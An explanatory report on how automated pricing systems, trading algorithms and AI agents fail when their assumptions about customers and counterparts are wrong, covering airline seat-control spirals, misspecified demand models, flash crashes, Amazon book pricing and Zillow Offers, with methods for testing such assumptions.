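# Automated traders, pricing systems and AI agents that misjudge the people they deal with

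## What an automated system assumes about the people it deals with

Programs do a large share of the world's buying, selling and pricing. Airlines use them to decide how many cheap seats to sell, investment funds to place large orders, and online shops to set prices. *AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025) gives estimates that programs conduct 60 to 70 per cent of financial trades. Companies have also begun to hand such work to AI agents, which are large language models that can take actions such as sending offers, setting prices or paying. All of these systems act on assumptions about how people will respond, and some of their best-known failures came from false assumptions.

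An airline that sells the same seats at two fares must decide how many to hold back for customers willing to pay the higher one. A standard method estimates that number from past high-fare sales and assumes that demand for high-fare tickets doesn't depend on how many cheap ones are on offer. But some customers who would pay the high fare buy the low one when they can. Offering more cheap seats therefore reduces high-fare sales, which lowers the next forecast, so the airline holds back fewer seats and high-fare sales fall again. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) showed in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* that this loop can drive the number of seats held back to its worst possible value, even with a good forecasting method.

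### A model of the counterpart

The counterpart is whoever is on the other side of the system's deal: a customer, seller, investor or rival, or software acting for one. A model of the counterpart gives, for each action a that the system could take, a probability for each response r that the counterpart could make. The usual notation is P(r|a), "the probability of r given a". The system also has a payoff u(a,r), which is what it gains if it does a and the counterpart responds with r. It weights each payoff by its probability, adds them up, and picks the action with the highest total:

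expected payoff of a = Σᵣ P(r|a) · u(a,r)

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys more general models, in which the prediction depends on the whole history of dealings and may concern the counterpart's goals as well as its next action. Many commercial systems contain no explicit P(r|a). A rule such as "charge 1 per cent less than the cheapest rival" contains no estimate of how buyers will behave, but it makes money only if they respond in certain ways. That dependence is an example of a behavioural assumption, which is what a system takes for granted about how counterparts will respond to its actions.

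*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives an example in which a seller calculates correctly from a false model and chooses the wrong price. The seller has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The seller does not know this. Suppose its model puts average sales at 40 minus 3 times the price. The model correctly predicts 34 units at a price of 2, but it also predicts 10 units at a price of 10, which would bring in 100. In the formula, the response r is the number of units sold and u is price times units, so the seller compares 68 with 100 and picks the high price. Past sales at the low price match the model perfectly, so they do not reveal the error.

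Seeing sales at the new price does not correct the seller's error. In the example the seller can adjust the line's starting level only between 33 and 40 and its slope only between 3 and 3.5, while true demand is 42 minus 4 times the price. The model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true behaviour. Once the seller has seen sales at a price of 10, the lines that fit best (37 minus 3.5 times the price is one of them) make the low price look better. Back at the low price, the original line fits best, and the high price looks better again. Esponda and Pouzo find only one equilibrium, in which the seller charges 2 thirty-five times out of thirty-six and 10 the other time, and believes that both prices earn the same. The loss here is small, about 2 per cent of revenue. In the airline's case the same combination of a misspecified model and constant re-estimation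 pushes revenue down flight after flight.

### Five assumptions that can fail

Some systems treat people's behaviour as independent of what the system does. In the formula, P(r|a) becomes P(r), a single forecast for every action. Ordinary machine learning makes this assumption, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, because it treats the source of its data as fixed whatever model is deployed. But a traffic service that predicts a clear road sends drivers there and fills it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had therefore overstated the problem in 1928, when he argued that this kind of feedback made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics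 alone. The practical danger is that a system can reach a point where retraining leaves it unchanged, because its own actions produce data that agree with it, even though another model would do better. This doesn't show up in the system's records, which contain little information about how people would respond to a model that nobody has deployed.

An automated system may also assume that the people who accept an offer are typical of those who receive it. Esponda and Pouzo describe a buyer who bids for an item without knowing its worth, and gets it if the bid at least matches the seller's asking price. If sellers of poor items ask for less, a bid wins mostly poor items. A buyer who treats asking price and worth as unrelated therefore expects an average item and gets a worse one. This is called adverse selection. An offer tends to attract mostly people for whom it is too generous, because they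 know something that whoever made the offer does not. The buyer sees both the asking price and the true worth after every round, but still does not learn that they are related, because its model does not allow for a connection.

Trading systems tend to assume that someone will always take the other side. How safe that assumption is depends on the orders waiting in the market. A bid is a proposal to buy at a stated price, and an offer, or ask, is a proposal to sell at one. Traders post both as limit orders, which wait until somebody accepts the price. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available. Suppose the best bids for a share are for 100 shares at $99 and 500 shares at $98. A market order to sell 50 shares gets $99 for each. An order to sell 300 fills the first bid and part of the second, for an average of $98.33. Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell quickly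 without moving the price far. It differs from volume, the amount that changes hands, which can be high even when few traders want to keep what they buy.

Several kinds of trader supply or use liquidity. Market makers post bids and offers together and earn the spread, which is the gap between them. High-frequency traders are firms whose computers trade very often and hold positions briefly. Fundamental buyers want the asset itself. Arbitrageurs buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which can carry a fall in one market into another. Investors usually give large orders to an execution algorithm, a program that splits each order into small ones and sends them to the market according to a rule. Many such orders are for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American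 companies.

Outside finance, automated pricing systems commonly treat a rival's price as evidence of what buyers will pay. This works when the rival knows something about buyers, but fails if the rival is copying prices too. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) describes such a case, in which two booksellers' programs raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $23,698,655.93.

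Economists judge such prices against two benchmarks. The competitive price is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price while the others keep theirs (a Nash equilibrium). The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Any price above the competitive price is supra-competitive, whether or not anyone agreed to it. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) explains that the competitive price rests on the assumption that each firm treats its rival's price as constant and chooses its own best price in response. This assumption fails when a rival's program reacts to price changes. Many such programs learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a method called reinforcement learning. In simulations, some of them have held prices at supra-competitive levels and others have moved to the competitive price, according to *How language model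 agents reshape price competition* (2026).

Finally, a system may assume that people choose as textbook theory predicts. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, gives the example of a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. In theory, the second player accepts any positive amount. Real people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the sum, so an agent that relies on the theory will lose deals it expected to close. Language models can make the same assumption even if nobody programmed it in. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found it in several models from 2024.

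### Telling this failure from others

A system can lose money for reasons unrelated to its assumptions about how people will respond, P(r|a). In most cases, those assumptions are at fault if the system would have done well had people behaved as it assumed. If it would still have done badly, the fault is somewhere else in the calculation.

The fault may be in the software, so that the program does not take the action its designers intended. A fault of this kind caused the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012. The fault may also be in the goal, u(a,r). If a shop tells its pricing program to maximise the number of sales, with no mention of profit, the program will set prices close to zero, even though it predicts customers' responses correctly. Or the program may act on false information.

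A false report caused American share prices to fall on 23 April 2013. Shortly after 1:07 p.m., hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*, later blamed a member of the Syrian Electronic Army for such a tweet from a prominent media organisation. The Dow Jones industrial average, an index of thirty large American companies, dropped from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1 per cent, and had recovered by 1:18 p.m., according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. KQED cited a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 companies briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

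A program that sold in response to the false tweet relied on the assumption that news of an attack makes investors sell. That assumption was correct, but anyone who sold near the bottom still lost money because there had been no attack. Privacy International, in *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading*, likewise says the algorithms worked as their designers intended.

That verdict covers only the programs that read the tweet, and there may have been few of them. Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex told Fortune, for *Tweet Retreat* (2013), that the first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds after the message, although most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds. Hunsader thought that people had sold first and programs had followed them. A program that sells because others are selling assumes that the others know something. This time they did not, so any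 program that followed them did misjudge people. In Dawn's report, by contrast, Joe Fox, founder of the online brokerage Ditto Trade, blamed computers and called the selling too fast for human beings. Karppi and Crawford note in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* that the event's speed and the algorithms' secrecy make causal claims difficult, so the question may never have a firm answer.

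Accounts of the crash of 6 May 2010 conflict in a similar way. Goehmann attributes it to small data errors, which would make it a case of false input. American regulators traced it to an execution algorithm that sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts at a pace tied to trading volume. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, said in *Crash Cart* that sellers were already having difficulty finding buyers. The sale could have gone through without much trouble if high volume had meant plenty of willing buyers, so on this account the algorithm's model of its counterparts was wrong. The regulators' account is more convincing, and Goehmann's own description of algorithms triggering one another fits it better than it fits data errors. The algorithm's goal was also poor, because its instructions covered volume but not price or time.

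In practice, the test requires somebody to write down the assumption before the system runs. After a loss, it is too easy to choose an assumption that makes the loss look like bad luck.

### When the counterpart is another machine

In several of the main cases, the automated system was dealing partly with other machines. According to the regulators' report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders accounted for over a third of E-Mini volume during the 2010 sale, trading nearly 140,000 contracts while typically holding no more than three or four thousand. The Amazon booksellers' programs were responding to each other.

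A good model of the counterpart depends on whether it is a person or a program. A program with a fixed rule is easier to predict than a person until its owner changes the rule. Programs with similar rules also tend to act together, while people's actions would be more spread out. Albrecht and Stone report that early methods for modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour to keep the problem manageable, and that later ones allow for counterparts that also learn. People may behave differently once they know they face a machine. Teo cites an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which people playing a number-guessing game chose significantly lower numbers, closer to the textbook solution, against language models than against other people.

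The main cases in which a system's model of its counterparts was wrong are these:

| Year | System | Assumption | What the counterparts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling index futures as share prices fall | Buyers will be there for everything the strategy sells | Too few bought on 19 October, and American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day |
| 2004 (study) | Airline seat control | Demand for high fares does not depend on how many cheap seats are on sale | Flexible customers bought the cheap seats |
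| 2010 | Execution algorithm selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts | High volume means willing buyers | High-frequency traders bought and quickly resold; buyers who would hold the contracts were scarce |
| 2011 | Two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon | A rival's price shows what buyers will pay | Each program answered the other's price, with no reference to what readers would pay |
| 2021 | Zillow Offers, which bought houses at prices based on an algorithm's estimates | Owners who accept an offer are typical | Owners accepted many offers that proved too high, and Zillow closed the business |
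| 2020s | Learning algorithms that set prices in simulated markets | A rival's price stays put | Rival algorithms reacted, and in some set-ups prices settled above the competitive level |
| 2025 (study) | Language models predicting choices between gambles | People take the option with the highest average payoff | People often chose otherwise |

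## Checking whether customers change their behaviour in response to the system

Before deploying a system that sets prices or rations cheap offers, its owner needs to know whether customers will change their behaviour in response to it. Airline seat control is a good first example because readers can follow its downward spiral flight by flight.

### How an airline decides how many seats to hold back

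An airline sells seats on a flight at a high fare, f₁, and a low fare, f₂. If it sells every seat to whoever asks first, it may have none left for late customers who would have paid more. It therefore sets a protection level, L, and stops selling low-fare tickets when only L seats remain. If L is too low, the airline turns away high-fare customers, and if L is too high, the plane leaves with empty seats.

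Littlewood's rule, which dates from 1972, finds the level by considering one seat at a time. Suppose the airline has protected L seats and is wondering about one more. Selling that seat cheaply brings in f₂ for certain. Holding it brings in f₁, but only if more than L customers want high-fare tickets. If D is the number who do, protecting the extra seat pays as long as

f₁ · P(D > L) > f₂

The probability on the left falls as L rises, so the airline keeps adding seats until the two sides are about equal. Rearranging gives the rule:

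P(D ≤ L) = 1 − f₂/f₁

L is the (1 − f₂/f₁) quantile of high-fare demand, which means that demand is at or below L on that share of flights. With fares of 1 and 0.7 the share is 0.3, so the airline protects L seats for high-fare customers, and demand from them will exceed L on 70 per cent of flights.

Airlines with many fares use extensions of the same idea. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, studied the internal data and code of a large American airline and found that it had used one of these, EMSRb, for more than 25 years. Talluri and van Ryzin (2001), in *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior*, report that managing seats this way often raises revenue by 2 to 8 per cent compared with manual controls or none.

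Littlewood's rule is correct if high-fare demand, D, does not depend on how many low-fare seats are on sale. If some customers buy the low fare when it is available and the high fare when it is not, D is larger when the low-fare seats run out early, so the airline can no longer estimate it as a single quantity.

### How updating drives the level down

In Kleywegt and colleagues' example, a flight has 100 seats and two fares, 1 and 0.7. The airline believes that about 75 low-fare customers arrive first, followed by about 75 high-fare customers. In fact, about 50 low-fare customers arrive first, then about 50 flexible ones, then about 50 who buy only high-fare tickets. The numbers vary randomly from flight to flight.

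From an average high-fare demand of 75, Littlewood's rule gives a protection level of 70. The best level is 95. If the airline closes the low fare after five sales, the flexible customers pay the high fare, so high-fare demand averages 100 and its 0.3 quantile is about 95. The plane fills at either level, and every seat sold at the low fare instead of the high one loses 0.3. When customers arrive in exactly their average numbers, the results are as follows:

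| Protection level | Low-fare tickets sold | High-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 95 | 98.5 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 91 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 82 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 |

An airline that stayed at 70 would lose about 8 per cent of its revenue, but airlines update their estimates after each departure. In the simulation, the airline counts the high-fare tickets it sold and treats that number as high-fare demand. It then makes a small correction to the level, L, after every flight, using a method called stochastic approximation. A standard version lowers L by 0.7 of a step if high-fare sales were at or below L, and raises it by 0.3 of a step if they were above. These corrections balance when sales are at or below L on 30 per cent of flights, as Littlewood's rule requires.

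The system never reaches that balance. Once the low fare closes, only L seats are left, so the airline can sell at most L high-fare tickets. It sold none before that, because earlier customers bought cheap ones. High-fare sales are at or below L on practically every flight, and the level drops each time, which frees more seats for the low fare. At first these seats go to people who would never have paid more, but below a level of about 50, flexible customers take them too. Even when the level is near zero, high-fare sales exceed it on only about half of flights, and they would have to do so on 70 per cent to hold it steady. Starting from a level of 100, the simulated airline ends up at the worst possible value and sells almost everything at the low fare.

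Better records would help a lot in this example. An airline that also counted the customers it turned away would find about 100 people wanting high-fare tickets at a level of 70, and would raise the level. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) describes a case where this remedy fails, because every customer would pay the high fare but buys the cheapest ticket on sale. Suppose 80 such customers want seats on each 100-seat flight, and the airline protects exactly as many seats as it expects high-fare customers. It starts by protecting 60. The first 40 customers buy cheap tickets and the other 40 pay the high fare, so it protects 40 seats on the next flight. This time 60 customers buy cheap tickets and 20 pay the high fare. It then protects 20, and all 80 buy cheap tickets. From then on the airline expects no high-fare demand and sees none. It has turned nobody away,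 so its records aren't missing any demand. It earns 56 a flight but could earn 80 by closing the low fare.

Staff can hide this effect by correcting the forecasts. At the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, EMSRb ignored customers switching between fares, flights, dates or competitors. Analysts adjusted the demand model upwards, which made the forecasts too high for 93 per cent of flights. The analysts may have been overconfident, or they may have been deliberately compensating for the method's known tendency to undervalue seats. When Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated less inflated forecasts and changed nothing else, revenue did not rise. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) finds a similar spiral in stock control. If a shop ignores the sales it lost while a product was out of stock, it orders less and runs out more often. The paper adds that no real inventory manager would follow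 such a forecast blindly. Replacing those managers with an automated system may therefore remove the corrections that kept the old system working.

### Why the data may not reveal the error

Esponda and Pouzo give a general account of where such learning can come to rest. Their concept, the Berk–Nash equilibrium, needs a measure of how badly a model fits. Let θ stand for one setting of the model's parameters, and let P_θ(r|a) be the probability that this setting gives to response r after action a. The true probability is P(r|a), and σ(a) is how often the system takes action a. The misfit is

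K(σ,θ) = Σₐ σ(a) · Σᵣ P(r|a) · ln[P(r|a) / P_θ(r|a)]

The inner sum is zero when the setting perfectly predicts the responses to action a, and positive otherwise. The system's behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if every action it uses looks best given its beliefs, and those beliefs include only settings with the smallest misfit the model allows. A Nash equilibrium would also require the beliefs to be true.

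A false belief can survive because the weight σ(a) is zero for any action the system never takes, so a wrong prediction about that action adds nothing to the misfit. The airline with 80 flexible customers correctly predicts no high-fare sales while the low fare is open. It also predicts no high-fare sales if it closed the low fare, but it would actually make 80. Because it never closes the low fare, it never observes this error.

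In other Berk–Nash equilibria, the data do contradict the model. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) stresses that the concept requires only the best available fit, even if that fit is imperfect. The seller in the previous section, who switches between prices of 2 and 10, comes to believe that sales are 40 minus 3⅓ times the price. At a price of 10, that formula predicts nearly 7 sales, but the true average is 2. Comparing predicted and actual sales separately at each price would expose this mistake, but the same comparison would find nothing wrong at the airline.

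The system may also never settle. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but this result does not guarantee convergence. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses a firm that chooses between two demand models, one favouring a high price and the other a low one. The firm uses Thompson sampling, which means that it picks a model at random, with the odds set by how much it currently believes each one, and acts as if that model were true. If each model fits better than the other at the price it recommends, the firm eventually sticks to one price, which depends partly on chance and may be the wrong one. If each model fits worse than the other at the price it recommends, the firm switches between the prices for ever, even though customers never change. If one model fits better at both prices,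 the firm comes to believe that model.

Esponda and Pouzo state the exact conditions under which more data help. Some setting of the model must match the true behaviour, and the data must leave only one possible prediction for every action, including actions the system has not tried. If several settings fit the data equally well, the system needs data from other actions. If no setting matches the true behaviour, someone has to change the model, because more data only increase the system's confidence in the best-fitting wrong answer.

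A wrong model can still lead to the right action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker whose tax rate rises with income but who thinks the rate is constant. If the worker estimates the rate from how much the tax bill changes as income changes, they choose the right amount of work, because they are right about the tax on the next pound. If they use their average tax rate instead, they work too much. The owner of an automated system should therefore worry most about whether its model correctly predicts what happens when the system changes its action.

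### Modelling the choice between offers

The direct repair is to predict what customers will choose from everything on sale. Talluri and van Ryzin replace separate demand forecasts with a probability that an arriving customer buys fare j when the set of fares S is available. If v is the value of keeping a seat for later, the airline should choose the set that maximises

R(S) − v · Q(S)

where R(S) is the expected revenue from one arriving customer and Q(S) is the probability that the customer buys anything.

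Their example has fares of $800, $500 and $450. Only three of the possible sets are ever worth offering:

| Fares on sale | Probability of a sale | Expected revenue | Best when a seat is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 0.3 | $240 | more than $450 |
| $800 and $450 | 0.8 | $465 | $200 to $450 |
| All three | 1.0 | $505 | less than $200 |

Here the $500 fare should open last. Adding it cuts the share of customers paying $800 from 30 to 10 per cent, so expected revenue rises by only $40 while the airline uses an extra 0.2 of a seat. Opening the $500 fare therefore pays only when a seat is worth less than $200. A system that treated the fares as separate products would open it before the $450 fare, because it brings in more per seat.

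Airlines often cannot see customers who looked at fares but didn't buy, so Talluri and van Ryzin estimate the number of arrivals and the choice probabilities together from sales data alone. Their method assumes that choices depend only on what is on sale at the time, so it leaves out customers who remember past prices or anticipate the seller's next move.

Simpler corrections keep the old method and add a probability that a customer who is refused a cheap ticket will buy an expensive one. In Eijken's simulations, one such correction weakened the spiral but did not end it. Cooper and Li (2012), however, proved in *On the Use of Buy Up as a Model of Customer Choice* that, under some assumptions, the estimates and seat limits converge even when no setting of the correction matches real customers' behaviour. They also found that the correction often works reasonably well. An owner who can't afford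 a full choice model may do well enough with one of these corrections, provided that somebody tests it over many rounds of updating.

Some current systems do model customers' choices. The clearest recent evidence comes from Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing*, who priced seat selection for an Asia-Pacific airline. Their system sorts bookings into segments and fits a choice model in each, which allows for customers choosing another kind of seat, or none, when a price rises. In a 23-week randomised trial covering 190,220 passengers in 48 markets, it raised seat revenue per passenger by 11.3 per cent compared with the airline's fixed prices. Because the comparison was with fixed prices, the trial does not show how much of the gain came from modelling choices and how much from adjusting prices at all. Zhang and colleagues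 also describe a 2025 system for pricing scheduled services at Amazon that uses choice models and allows for customers judging a price against a reference price.

*Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) reports another live airline trial on optional extras, which set prices using estimates of what customers would have done at different prices. For tickets themselves, *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) still names the independence assumption as the main weakness of the classical models and proposes replacements to avoid the spiral. Recent products may still make this assumption, so a buyer should ask the supplier what happens to predicted high-fare sales when the low fare closes.

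### Varying prices on purpose

A choice model needs examples of customers facing different offers, but a system that always takes the action with the best estimated result may produce very few. Gatti Pinheiro, Defoin-Platel and Regin (2022) explain in *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* that the system's estimates may then never reach the true values, however much data it collects. They cite research in which misjudging customers' price sensitivity by 20 per cent reduced revenue by up to 4 per cent.

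One remedy, controlled variance pricing, forbids prices too close to the average of past prices and narrows the forbidden range as data accumulate. Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty about price sensitivity from expected revenue, so the system accepts less income when a price would reduce that uncertainty enough. They simulated an airline with ten fares from $50 to $230. On a scale where random pricing scores 0 and pricing with full knowledge of customers scores 100, their best version scored 78, seven points above a conventional system. Versions that experimented more earned less revenue. The simulated airline had unlimited seats and a demand model of the correct form, so a real airline should expect worse results.

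Experiments cannot fix a model that has no correct setting, as the endless switching found by Dai and colleagues shows. Rivals' price changes can also distort the results. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) reports that if a competitor's price changes happen to coincide with the seller's own and the seller does not observe them, part of their effect is included in the estimate for the seller's price. Sellers that leave rivals' prices out of their estimates altogether can end up charging more than the competitive price, according to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026). Randomising each price independently, on a schedule unrelated to demand or rivals, makes such coincidences less likely.

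### Customers who wait for discounts

Some customers respond to what they expect to be on sale later, unlike flexible customers, who respond to what is on sale today. Suppose a coat costs $100 now, is worth $120 to a customer, and may later sell for $70. Buying now gives the customer a gain of $20. Waiting gives a gain of $50 if the discount comes and the coat is still there, so waiting is better if the chance of both is above 40 per cent. Each time a system marks down unsold stock, it raises this chance. As customers notice, more of them wait, full-price sales fall, and the system has more unsold stock to mark down. If it treats weak full-price sales as weak demand, it will also start the next season with lower prices.

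Short experiments miss changes in customers' behaviour because customers take time to learn. A two-week discount shows the extra sales but ends before anyone has changed their habits. Changing the price at random from day to day makes customers look more sensitive to price than they would be to a lasting change, because those who can wait move their purchases from expensive days to cheap ones.

*Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (2024) studies a seller whose customers compare today's price with a reference price formed from earlier ones, so the seller's experiments change the reference price. Even after the seller has learned how customers respond, the reference price may be far from where the best policy would have put it, and the seller may need time to move it there.

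Sellers can also make waiting less attractive, so that they don't have to predict it. Many airline fares are available only until 7, 14 or 21 days before departure, and Hortaçsu and colleagues note that these limits set the lowest price the airline can offer at any time. A traveller who waits past a limit loses access to the fares it covers. However, the airline also gives up some late discounts that would have filled empty seats.

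### Running the check

The check can begin in simulation. The owner creates artificial customers, makes a realistic share of them flexible or willing to wait, and lets the system sell to them and update itself for as many rounds as it will face in several years of use. Kleywegt and colleagues simulated 2,000 flights, or more than five years of daily departures. A month's pilot could fail to reveal a decline that slow. The owner should run the simulation from both high and low starting settings, because these may affect where the system ends up.

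With real customers, the owner should vary the number of cheap offers at random across comparable flights, shops or markets, including numbers the system would not choose. In the 100-seat example, the airline's false model predicts an average of 68 or 69 high-fare sales at a protection level of 70, and the true average is about 70, so the records seem to confirm the model. At a level of 95, the model predicts about 75 and the true average is about 93, so a handful of flights would expose the error, though real demand varies more and would need a larger trial. To detect whether customers are waiting for discounts, the owner should keep each market's discount policy unchanged for months. Some markets should stay on fixed settings throughout as a comparison, with their sales kept out of the system's updates.

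For every sale, the owner should record what else was on sale at that moment, because a customer who paid a high fare may have had no cheaper seat to choose. The records should also include searches that ended without a purchase, the dates of price changes, each forecast made before the sale, rivals' prices where possible, and every correction by staff. Part of the trial should run without those corrections, with a limit on losses set beforehand.

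| Pattern in the records | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High-fare sales are lower where the system offered more cheap seats | Customers are switching to the cheaper offer | Model the choice between offers |
| Forecasts and protection levels fall together, while markets on fixed settings sell as before | The system is reacting to its own effect on sales | Stop the updates, restore the earlier level and change the model |
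| Prices keep swinging between the same values with no outside cause | Each price produces data that count against it | Change the model, since more data will not settle it |
| Full-price sales fall over months where discounts are frequent, and jump when a discount starts | Customers are waiting | Limit discounts or tie them to fixed conditions |

Revenue per potential customer, including those who looked but did not buy, is a more useful measure than forecast accuracy, and should be compared with the same figure in the markets on fixed settings. Accurate forecasts should not be enough for the system to pass, because the airline with 80 flexible customers forecast its high-fare sales perfectly once those sales had fallen to zero.

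## Checking who accepts the system's offers

Suppose a company buys houses online, and its program values a house at $300,000. Houses with this estimate are equally likely to be worth $270,000, $300,000 or $330,000. Their owners know the true value and will accept 5 per cent less for a quick sale. If the company offers $300,000, owners of the $270,000 and $300,000 houses sell, but owners of the $330,000 houses refuse because they want at least $313,500. The houses the company buys are worth $285,000 on average, so it overpays by an average of $15,000 even though its estimates are unbiased.

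Other offers give these results:

| Offer | Owners who accept | Average worth of the houses bought | Gain or loss per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| $256,500 | The worst third | $270,000 | +$13,500 |
| $285,000 | The worst two thirds | $285,000 | 0 |
| $300,000 | The worst two thirds | $285,000 | −$15,000 |
| $313,500 | All | $300,000 | −$13,500 |

The company gains nothing by offering $285,000, because homeowners know more than it does. If they knew no more than the company, all of them would accept and it would gain $15,000 a house. It can make money by offering $256,500, but only by buying the worst houses and losing two thirds of its customers.

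The average overpayment has two parts. If p is the offer and V is what a house is worth, then

p − E[V | accept] = (p − E[V]) + (E[V] − E[V | accept])

E[V] is the average value of all the houses that receive the offer, and E[V | accept] is the average value of those whose owners accept it. The first bracket is how far the offer exceeds the average value of all the houses, and the second is the cost of adverse selection. At an offer of $300,000, the first is zero and the second is $15,000.

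Now suppose the company offers $315,000 because its forecast of the housing market is 5 per cent too high. Every owner accepts. The houses are worth $300,000 on average, so the company again loses an average of $15,000 on each. This time there is no adverse selection, because the houses it buys are typical. The size of a loss therefore does not show its cause, which makes the best-known case in the field hard to interpret.

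### Zillow Offers

Zillow is an American property website known for its free estimates of house prices. Lambert (2022), in *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*, traces the company's house-buying business, Zillow Offers, from its 2018 pilots in Phoenix and Las Vegas. Zillow planned to buy houses directly from their owners, charge a service fee of 5 to 9 per cent, and resell quickly. The chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors to expect up to $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years.

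On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2021, Zillow (2021) said its plan required it to forecast house prices three to six months ahead, and that it aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on the houses it sold. Barton said it had offered sellers "a fair market price from the start", which is the $300,000 offer in the example above. The service fee therefore had to cover any losses from adverse selection as well as the cost of running the business.

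The pandemic interrupted house sales in 2020, and then prices rose at a record rate. After a good first quarter in 2021, Zillow's managers decided to buy faster. Revenue from Zillow Offers reached $1.17 billion in the third quarter, up from $186 million a year earlier. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company bought 9,680 houses in the same three months and sold only 3,032.

Lambert follows one of these purchases through public records. The owners of a house outside Cincinnati listed it for $338,500 in the summer of 2021. Zillow paid $350,000, relisted it almost immediately at $366,000, and sold it three months later for $329,000. Zillow had paid $11,500 more than the asking price, which is evidence of what the owners thought the house was worth, although houses often sold above the asking price that summer.

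In October Zillow said it would sign no more contracts to buy houses that year, blaming a backlog of renovations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*. On 2 November it announced that it would close the house-buying business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get (Zillow, 2021). The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the same quarter as that reduction. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on houses it had already agreed to buy.

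The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) gives an average loss of about $25,000 per house sold, before interest, and notes that the houses in the sell-off sold faster and at smaller losses than Zillow had expected.

Less information is available about how many owners accepted. Barton said on the call that only about 10 per cent of serious sellers who asked for an offer had sold to Zillow. That figure covers the whole life of the business, so it does not show whether a larger share accepted in 2021, when Zillow was buying faster.

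### Research on algorithmic house buyers

iBuyers are companies that buy houses online at prices set by an algorithm. The main study of them, *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020), uses sales records from 2013 to 2018 for Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a county outside Atlanta. The records include more than 6,000 purchases and sales by iBuyers.

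Owners accepted less for a quick sale. iBuyers paid 3.6 per cent less than other buyers for similar houses, or about $9,000 less on an average house, and charged fees at least as high as an estate agent's. They resold the houses for 1.6 per cent more than other sellers got, for a margin of about 5 per cent before costs.

Buchak and colleagues then looked for signs that iBuyers lacked information. A simple formula based on a house's recorded features, its location and the date explained over 80 per cent of the variation in prices in sales involving an iBuyer and 68 per cent in other sales. Other buyers seem to respond to things the records leave out, such as the view or a neglected house next door, which the owner also knows about. iBuyers behaved as if they knew they were at a disadvantage, buying none of the quarter of houses that were hardest to price with such a formula. Among the houses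 they did buy, they earned their lowest returns on those that were harder to price.

To measure the effect, the researchers built a model of a housing market. An owner who wants to move can list the house, which takes about 90 days, or sell to an iBuyer in 15. About 11 per cent of houses have a hidden fault. The owner knows about it, and an ordinary buyer would find it during a careful inspection. The iBuyer bases its price on only a "good" or "bad" signal, which is sometimes wrong. It discovers the fault after buying the house and pays for the repair.

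When the signal becomes less reliable, the iBuyer has to lower its offers to cover the faulty houses it buys by mistake. Lower offers drive away owners of sound houses, so a larger share of the remaining sellers have faulty ones, and the iBuyer has to lower its offers again. If the signal carries no information, the iBuyers' share of sales falls from about 5 per cent to just above 1 per cent. Valuing houses more slowly and carefully does not help much. In another simulation, an intermediary that matched the iBuyers' accuracy by taking ten more days to complete each purchase had a share below 1 per cent, because the owners who sell to iBuyers are mostly in a hurry.

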